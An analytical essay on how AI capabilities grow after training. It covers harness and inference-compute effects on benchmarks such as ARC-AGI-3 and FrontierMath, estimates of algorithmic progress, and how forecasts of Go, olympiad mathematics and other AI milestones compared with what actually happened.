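"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" reviews techniques applied to AI systems after their initial training. Most of them improved benchmark performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the extra training usually cost less than 1% of the original. Several of these techniques are now standard, so developers can't get the same gains from them again.

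The largest figures are the least reliable. The 3,900 figure comes from human ratings of how well a model followed instructions, which is what its extra training had rewarded. A gain also looks huge where ordinary training hardly helps. For one maths benchmark, the interpolation method gave a gain of 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues called some of these estimates implausibly high.

The unit doesn't apply when a harness lets a model do something that no amount of training could. A model without web access can't look up this morning's news, however large it is. In such cases, an addition that takes little work produces a difference in kind, by Adler's definition, although the network has not changed.

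### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games with two harnesses. The Standard harness treats every company's models alike and carries forward only the notes that a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises the record when it gets too long. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

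In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why this matters. The official harness discarded the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves as well. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra supports the same conclusion.

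ARC Prize also varied how much Astra reasoned before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| very high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

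Going from low to maximum effort raised Astra's score by 45 points with the Standard harness, but by less than one point with the other harness, where the score was already close to 100%. The value of more inference compute therefore depended on the harness. When the harness discarded the model's reasoning, a little reasoning was worse than none. Maximum effort also cost the least, presumably because a model that plans well wastes fewer moves. Testing Astra only at low effort in the Standard harness would have produced a score of 17.5%, although the model could score 99.9%.

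The technology site TNW reported in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also printed, used scores from two different harnesses: 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. On the Standard harness alone, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

Results from other tests differ on how much a harness matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases in which only the harness changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one harness and 34% with another, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison of three harnesses and five models, with the analysis planned in advance, in which a single model's score differed by up to 28 points between harnesses.

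Yet *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which ran models on software tasks with three harnesses, found that the choice of harness had almost no effect on accuracy for two of the models. A third model scored 6 to 8 points lower in one harness. Across all the runs, the choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The harness mostly affected token use. Kimi K3, for example, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. *BankerToolBench* (2026) likewise found that the harness had a modest effect on the quality of investment-banking work and a large effect on running time.

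These results are compatible if a harness matters mainly when it keeps the model from using an ability it already has. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* compared three competent coding harnesses. The 34-point gaps came from comparing a coding harness with a general-purpose one, and ARC Prize's Standard harness discards reasoning that OpenAI trains its models to rely on. Fixing a bad harness can bring a large one-time gain.

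### Buying more attempts

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of which are still open. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 that he considered important and difficult and that were still unsolved as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Astra solved two, with one attempt at each problem and a budget of $300 per attempt. Four other leading models solved none.

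Epoch AI then gave Astra larger budgets, more attempts and different set-ups, and it solved three more.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the three extra problems cost more than $300, so the official budget would have stopped Astra before it finished, and its score of two was partly a result of that limit. But Epoch AI's total spending rose about 11-fold, from about $20,000 to over $220,000, while the number of problems solved rose from two to five. The extra spending helped only with problems just beyond Astra's reach. Another 172 attempts, spread over most of the remaining problems, solved nothing. Since the set-ups varied too, the results don't isolate the effect of inference compute.

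AI systems soon solved some of the problems that remained after those 172 failures. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, including 12 on which Astra had failed. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

### From 3 to 60 times a year

The gains from better training methods are harder to measure than those from better harnesses, because few people can afford to train the same model twice with different methods. Researchers usually estimate how fast the training computation needed for a given level of ability falls. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, quotes estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. At those rates, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 1.6 to 5.5 over five months, the time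 between AlphaGo's two famous matches, and by a factor of 9 to 3,600 over two years.

The low estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues took a standard formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters and the amount of training text, and let each parameter and each word count for more every year. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they fitted this formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a factor of 2.7 a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of general text, and not later stages such as training to reason.

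*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a broader measure of ability, the one behind Epoch's index, and assumes that

capability = k·log(training computation) + b

The constant k measures how much extra computation helps. The researchers estimated it from three families of LLaMA models. Within each family, Meta trained models of several sizes by the same method. The researchers attributed b, the part of a model's capability that computation did not explain, to better methods. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168, so the yearly factor is e^(0.297/0.168), about 6. But the estimate of k comes from only twelve models. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives a factor of 4, using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20, and the uncertainty across all three families runs from 1 to 50.

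The estimate of 60 instead measures how quickly the training needed to reach a given level of ability falls. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and found a median factor of 16 a year across ability levels and a weighted average of nearly 60. Factors for individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000, which a reader on the forum LessWrong took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The reader also suspected that two wastefully trained models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had driven the result, but withdrew that objection after Scher excluded them and got a median of 16 and a weighted average of 44.

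Companies with weaker models can improve faster than the leader because they can train on the leading model's answers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the ability of the model it was trained to imitate, with 3% of the training computation. This technique doesn't help a company whose model is already the best. The estimates of 3 and 60 could therefore both be right, but the 60 is the wrong one for predicting how much a leading system will improve.

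In the same essay, Anson Ho, who led the work behind the estimate of 3, guesses that the factor is about 10 a year when all stages of training are included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He suspects that much of this gain comes from better data. He also concedes that his earlier estimate assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same ability.

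Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, question whether a single yearly rate makes sense. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of small sizes. According to Epoch AI's account of the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10^15 operations of training and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16, so the gain from the same invention grew with the amount of computation.

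Methods can appear to improve when nobody has changed them. Suppose a company trains the same transformer every year with ten times as much computation as the year before. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises every year, even though it is no more efficient than last year's transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to transformers and a better balance between network size and training data together account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. The figure is rough because they extrapolated from experiments many thousands of times smaller than real training runs.

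### Why the next gain is hard to foresee

Improvements rarely combine as their separate effects would predict. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several changes to a small network, the result was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7 times. Davidson and colleagues describe six techniques that DeepMind added one after another to AlphaCode, a program for coding contests. The share of problems solved started at 6.7% and, after each addition, was 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and 12.2%. Three additions lowered the score slightly, and most of the gain came from two others. AlphaGo's main parts combined more predictably.

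A method that helps one model can also do little for another. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking rules with five harnesses. One model obeyed the rules most often of the four when a reviewer checked its work, and least often when it had to find the rules by searching. However, the evidence that harnesses affect models differently fell just short of the usual standard. Asking a model to think step by step helps large models more than small ones, but Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small experiments and fail in large ones.

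Even with a reliable formula, predicting these gains would require knowing how much work the developer plans to do. In October 2015, DeepMind's staff knew what they planned to try before March, but the public did not. Little has changed since. Epoch AI notes that the most impressive mathematical results by AI have come from inside companies that disclose little about how many problems they tried or how much they spent.

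A test shows what a system did with one harness and one budget, but not the most it could do. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that the model had solved ten open problems in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a report that two models already on sale, Sol and Claude Fable, then solved one of the ten in their ordinary chat windows. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said Fable had reproduced about half of the ten within a day from a generic prompt. Alpöge works for the company that makes Fable, and it is much easier to choose a problem once someone has shown that a model can solve it. Still, the older models apparently had some of this ability before anyone tested them for it.

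Davidson and colleagues recommend treating the result of any test of dangerous abilities as a lower bound. A developer would introduce safeguards at a lower score than the one it fears, to leave room for later improvements.

### Where gains level off

There is also good evidence that a single line of work runs into limits. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score that developers could get from a given amount of pre-training. It fitted curves to earlier generations and checked them against later ones. On four of six benchmarks, the limits estimated from earlier models still held to within 2%, so years of better fine-tuning had hardly moved them. The limit for mathematics kept rising. A developer's methods may therefore improve very quickly in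 the subjects it concentrates on and slowly elsewhere.

Harnesses seem to matter less as models improve. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), scores on a set of software problems ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across harnesses for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Some of this narrowing is expected near the top of a scale, but the gap also shrinks in log-odds, from 0.8 to 0.2. However, the survey compared fewer harnesses for the newer models. Strong models can also make up for what a harness lacks. Astra wrote its own tools for each game when ARC Prize let it run code, including a maze solver to which it later added rules for combat and moving guards.

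Some gains are fast only because spending starts from a low base. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post, predicts that progress on long tasks will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of developers' computing budgets. A company that spends 1% of its computing budget on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold by spending 9% more in total, but one that already spends half would need a total budget five and a half times as large.

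The leading models may be improving mainly because they are trained with more computation. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes most of their progress to training computation, which grew almost 5,000-fold while methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times as efficient. The study left out reasoning models, which are the main reason to think methods have become more important since.

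When one method levels off, developers often turn to another. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he had raised his estimate of how much improved harnesses could still help on very large tasks, even though there is little room for gains on short ones. AlphaGo reached a similar limit in 2015, when going from 176 GPUs to 280 added only 28 rating points, but the program still gained roughly 600 points by the following March.

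## Forecasts compared with results

Long before AlphaGo, Go players and programmers guessed when a computer would beat the best professionals, and many of their guesses survive in forum threads, magazines and books. Other people made forecasts between AlphaGo's two matches, when the main unknown was how much the program would improve with five more months of work. More recent forecasters have often given probabilities for precisely stated results, which makes their forecasts easier to score.

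### Dates for Go before AlphaGo

Forecasters had a fairly clear trend to work from. According to the blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, the program Zen ranked 1 dan on the KGS server in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. But progress was uneven. In an annual challenge against young trainee professionals, the handicap that programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and at another point stayed the same for three years.

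Many people who saw this progress still expected a long wait. In 2011 a player in the forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS* called the progress stunning and put better-than-human play "maybe 10 years" away. In March 2012, the month Zen beat Masaki Takemiya with a four-stone handicap, Althofer asked other Go players in *Provocative Question* what would come next. One guessed that a program would first beat a professional without a handicap in about ten years, but it took three and a half. Another thought that a top player would probably never lose to a program that gave them a handicap, but in January 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and won.

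A poll from the same month shows the opposite error. *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012) asked when a program would hold 7 dan on that server, and 22 of the 27 voters answered less than two years. An experimental version of Zen reached 7 dan in January 2016, almost four years later, but held it only briefly. Nobody had chosen the option of three to five years. The voters had just watched Zen climb a rank a year and expected that pace to continue, but progress slowed shortly afterward.

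The best-known forecast came from Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone. He told *Wired* in 2014 that a program's win without a handicap was maybe ten years away, but added that he did not like to make predictions. People who quote the forecast usually omit that caveat. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave a similar date in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that programs had been improving by about one dan a year and that, at this rate, they might beat the world champion in about a decade. But that rate implies an earlier date. The best programs were then beating 9-dan professionals with a four-stone handicap, which put them about 3.5 stones behind. At one stone a year, they would have caught up around the end of 2017, and that forecast would have been wrong by less than two years. One way to get a decade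 is to count each of the nine professional grades as a full stone, when they are only about a third of a stone apart.

Two forecasters did better. Brundage reports that Hiroshi Yamashita, who writes Go programs, extended the trend in 2011 and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in four years, one year too early. In early 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long a superhuman Go program would take to build, and Bowling said five years at most.

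| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum player | 2011 | Better than humans in maybe 10 years | About 5 years |
| Yamashita | 2011 | Better than humans in 4 years | About 5 years |
| 22 of 27 forum voters | 2012 | Steady 7 dan on KGS within 2 years | Brief 7 dan after almost 4 years |
| Coulom | 2014 | Win without a handicap in maybe 10 years | Under 2 years |
| Bostrom | 2014 | World champion beaten in about 10 years | 2 to 3 years |
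| Bowling | 2015 | Superhuman within 5 years | Just over 1 year |

Yamashita was partly lucky. Brundage notes that progress slowed after 2011, and that Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date had he repeated the calculation in early 2015. Programs fell behind his line during the slowdown and AlphaGo then brought them back near it, so two errors largely cancelled out. Bowling's answer was safer because it only set a latest date. He also had newer evidence than Coulom or Bostrom. In December 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey described a neural network that beat the free program GNU Go in 86% of games without looking ahead. An *MIT Technology Review* headline that month, listed on the Chess Programming Wiki, suggested that neural networks would soon beat the best human players. Ten days after Clark and Storkey's paper, DeepMind described its own network, which predicted experts'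 moves better than any other group's.

It is therefore misleading to say that experts in general thought Go was ten years away, although that view was common. Brundage knew of no careful survey of expert opinion before AlphaGo, and he suspected that people had picked out the most pessimistic remarks afterwards. Wrong forecasts make better stories than accurate ones like Bowling's. Victoria Krakovna, an AI researcher, said in January 2016 that many experts had not expected a program to master Go within the next decade.

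Forecasting a date is also harder than forecasting a level, because the effect of a small error in the rate of progress grows with the time it takes to close the gap. Depending on the starting year, the public record of games before AlphaGo gives a rate of about 0.6 to 1.5 stones a year. Forecasts for the following year based on those two rates differ by less than one stone. But with 3.5 stones left to gain, the slower rate gives a wait of about six years and the faster one just over two.

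None of these trends included a large company's decision to work on the problem. The website computer-go.info lists corporate sponsorship among the reasons programs improved, and dates it from early 2016 "and probably earlier but privately".

### Guessing how a program would do it

Some people had a good idea of what kind of program would succeed, though they made no useful forecast of the date. The Wikipedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that Go would be harder to program than chess. He thought that programmers would have to formalise the principles of good strategy or else "design a learning program". Programmers never managed to formalise those principles, but DeepMind designed a learning program fifty years later. He also got the order of the two games right, since a program beat the world chess champion 19 years before one beat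 Lee Sedol.

In Althöfer's thread, a player posting as gowan argued that solid professional strength would require a new approach, because programs based on Monte Carlo tree search still had no good way to evaluate a position. Another player replied that a program only has to pick good moves, not understand Go. Both had a point. AlphaGo's value network supplied the missing evaluation, and on a single machine the program was almost 500 rating points weaker without it. But the network only estimates who will win, and human players mean far more than that by understanding.

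Althofer gave up on a good forecast too soon. He wrote that several programmers had told him in the previous two years that tree search would soon reach a limit, and that he had simply believed them. After Zen's wins in March 2012, he no longer knew what to expect and thought further progress might be possible. Over the next three years, however, no program improved on Zen's four-stone result against top professionals.

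One forecast by specialists was right about the result but wrong about the method. *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) predicted that programs would eventually play as well as the best professionals. Müller and his colleagues had developed Fuego, which in 2009 beat a top professional without a handicap on a small 9-by-9 board. The article argued that the best solution was to skip evaluating positions entirely and rely on random games guided by "a dash of knowledge". AlphaGo still used tree search, with a policy network that supplied much more knowledge than the article had suggested. But it also evaluated positions, and AlphaGo Zero dropped the random games.

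The article's forecast of the result deserves little credit, because a prediction that something will happen "eventually" can never be proved wrong. Its forecast of the method could more easily have been wrong, and was about half right. Nobody in this group predicted that a superhuman program would have a weakness like KataGo's.

### The five months between the matches

DeepMind announced its win over Fan Hui on 27 January 2016, three months after the games, and said that AlphaGo would play Lee Sedol in March. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) collected reactions from AI researchers. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, noted that the world's best players were considerably stronger than Fan Hui. But because Fan Hui had not won a single formal game, Russell could not confidently predict that humans would stay ahead for much longer. Bart Selman of Cornell thought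 that superhuman play now seemed quite likely to be within reach.

Russell's reasoning was sound. A player who wins every game could be slightly or enormously stronger than the opponent, so five wins set a lower limit on AlphaGo's strength but no upper limit. Fan Hui's two wins in informal games did suggest an upper limit, but only for the version that played in October.

Go professionals based their forecasts mostly on that October version. They studied its published games, found mistakes in them, and expected Lee to win. Lee told reporters in February that he expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. The day before the first game, after DeepMind's staff explained how the program chose its moves, he said he might not win 5–0.

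The professionals judged the October program accurately. If Lee's rating was about 3,500, as Brundage estimated, that version was some 350 points weaker. It would have had about an 11% chance of winning each game against him and roughly a 1% chance of winning a five-game match. The professionals' mistake was to treat a program still in development like a human opponent, whose strength hardly changes in five months.

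The public forecasting sites allowed for more improvement. On 8 March, the day before the match, forecasters on Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, and those on Metaculus gave it 64%. Both figures had been fairly stable for weeks. A forecast of 65% can mostly reflect uncertainty about how much DeepMind had improved AlphaGo since October, rather than a belief that the two players were almost equal. For example, someone might have thought that AlphaGo had gained either 200 points, which would give it about a 15% chance of winning the match, or 600, which would give it about 94%. If they gave the larger gain a probability of 63%, they would also arrive at 65%.

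People later remembered these forecasts as worse than they were. In his discussions with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee, and that he had bet on their side. A reader checked the two sites and found the figures above. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant superforecasters in particular, and the two sites were open to anyone. He may be right about that group, but the match did not surprise the crowd as a whole. The news about Fan Hui in January had been the larger surprise.

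Brundage made the most explicit forecast, in an analysis he posted on his website ten days before the first game. He started from DeepMind's hardware tests, in which AlphaGo had two seconds for each move. In Seoul it would have closer to five minutes, or 150 times as long. Brundage assumed that extra time would help about as much as extra chips had, and extrapolated from the tests to a rating of about 3,500, roughly Lee's level.

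We can check his result with a simpler calculation. Going from 176 GPUs to 280, about two-thirds of a doubling, added 28 points, or 42 points per doubling. Multiplying the time by 150 is just over seven doublings, which would add about 300 points. The largest set-up in the test had a rating of 3,168, so the total is a little under 3,500. Brundage warned that the gains might shrink at higher levels, and Grace had found this in older Go programs, so the figure was probably somewhat high for the October program.

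Besides hardware, Brundage considered improvements to the program itself, which Demis Hassabis had said the team was working on in every way. Brundage took Hassabis's apparent confidence as evidence, because Hassabis could see how the current version did against the October one. He concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning. DeepMind later rated the March version more than 200 points above Brundage's projection.

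The people who expected Lee to win had correctly judged the program they had seen, but Brundage was right about the match because he also asked what DeepMind would change before it. He started from a trend and allowed for further work, though he could not say how many points that work would add. The best available number was AlphaGo's current score against its October version, but only DeepMind had it, and the public had only Hassabis's manner to go by.

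Even Yudkowsky, who expected large jumps, thought after AlphaGo's first wins that the next one would take longer than it did. In a note added after Lee won the fourth game, he wrote that "we may not know for several years" what truly superhuman play against a top professional looks like. Ten months later, AlphaGo Master won its 60 online games against professionals.

### Forecasts with probabilities attached

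One correct forecast of one match is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Brundage later made a series of forecasts about AI and scored them himself. In 2016 he plotted the scores of programs that learn to play several dozen Atari video games, on a scale where 0% is the score from random play and 100% is a professional games tester's score. He drew a straight line and an exponential curve through the data, and guessed that the best program's median score at the end of the year would be between them, at 190% to 250%. One new result was near the bottom of that range and another was near the top.

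For 2017, he gave an 80% chance that the median score would be between 300% and 500%, and a system called Ape-X reached 434%. However, Ape-X used far more computing than earlier programs. The best result he knew of that used about as much computing as those programs was 223%, well below his range. His forecast was therefore accurate about the best system's score but too high as a guide to how fast the methods were improving.

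Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, reports an average Brier score, or squared error, of 0.22 for the whole set. Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. His three numerical forecasts for Atari averaged 0.12. Four others failed, including a 70% chance of "impressive" progress in applying what a program has learned on one task to another, and a 60% chance that speech recognition would be essentially solved. Brundage concluded that he had done best where he knew the field or could extend a numerical trend, and worst where he had relied on a few enthusiastic experts or a sense that a subject was fashionable. Only eleven forecasts were scored, and one more failure at 70% would have raised his average to about 0.24, so the average barely distinguishes his forecasts from always answering 50%.

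The Forecasting Research Institute held a much larger tournament in 2022. It asked superforecasters and specialists whether, by 2025, an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard. The tournament had three more questions about AI, on the scores language models would reach on standard tests. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the specialists gave 24.6%.

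Both groups did poorly, but their four errors were not independent. All four questions depended on how fast language models would improve, so anyone who underestimated that would do badly on every one. The olympiad question also had a sharp threshold. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. If that year's exam had been slightly easier, the forecasts could have looked even worse, though the systems would have been no better.

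Yudkowsky and Christiano never agreed on a bet about coding, but they did record probabilities for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Around the end of 2021, Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. AI systems reached gold-medal level in 2025, so both men had been too pessimistic. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but his probability was about twice Christiano's, so the result should shift an observer's odds between them by only a factor of about two. Christiano had also given a 4% chance to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem. The 2025 systems solved the other five problems but not that one.

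Experts were still underestimating progress in 2026. LiveCodeBench Pro uses problems from programming contests, and very few human contestants can solve those in its "Hard" section. The experts' median forecast for the best score in 2026 was 14%, but a model reached 33% on one of the problem sets. The odds of success were about three times what the experts had expected, though a modest error about ability can produce that much difference on the S-curves that describe most benchmarks. That problem set may also have been easier than the others.

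The experts' forecast for METR's time horizon was roughly right about the level but about half a year too late. Their median for the longest tasks that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. The measured horizon reached 3.1 hours in May. Even at the slowest of METR's three growth rates, which doubles the horizon every 196 days, it would pass the forecast in under four more weeks.

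It may be impossible to score this forecast exactly, because the result depends on how METR runs the benchmark, and METR changed both its tasks and its method in early 2026. The new method lowered recent models' results by up to 20%. At 3.4 hours, a 20% reduction would be about 40 minutes, more than twice the gap between the forecast and the May result.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Forecasters have also expected too much. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research within about two years. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, eight months of progress in the scenario would take about a year. The group judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on schedule, but these are easier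 to grade generously.

This error is much smaller than Coulom's. The scenario was also not the group's central estimate, since Kokotajlo's median date for its main events was 2028 when it came out. AI progress in 2025 was slower than "AI 2027" projected, and in 2026 it was faster than the median expert expected. An average of the two forecasts would probably have been more accurate than either.

On Metaculus, the median date for the first "weakly general" AI moved later between 2025 and 2026, even though models improved quickly in that time. Forecasters may have been too optimistic before, but a median date can also move later without any change of opinion. If someone always thinks an event has a 25% chance of happening in the coming year, their median date stays about 2.4 years away until the event happens, so it moves a year later every year.

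The wording of the question also matters. To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass a strict conversation test against human judges, answer questions about ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from a limited amount of play. Brundage had predicted, with 70% confidence, superhuman play at that game by the end of 2017, and was wrong. The date depends on when a system passes the last of the four tests, and on someone running all four on the same system. The question could stay open even after a company had built a model that does most office work, if nobody had tested the model on Montezuma's Revenge.
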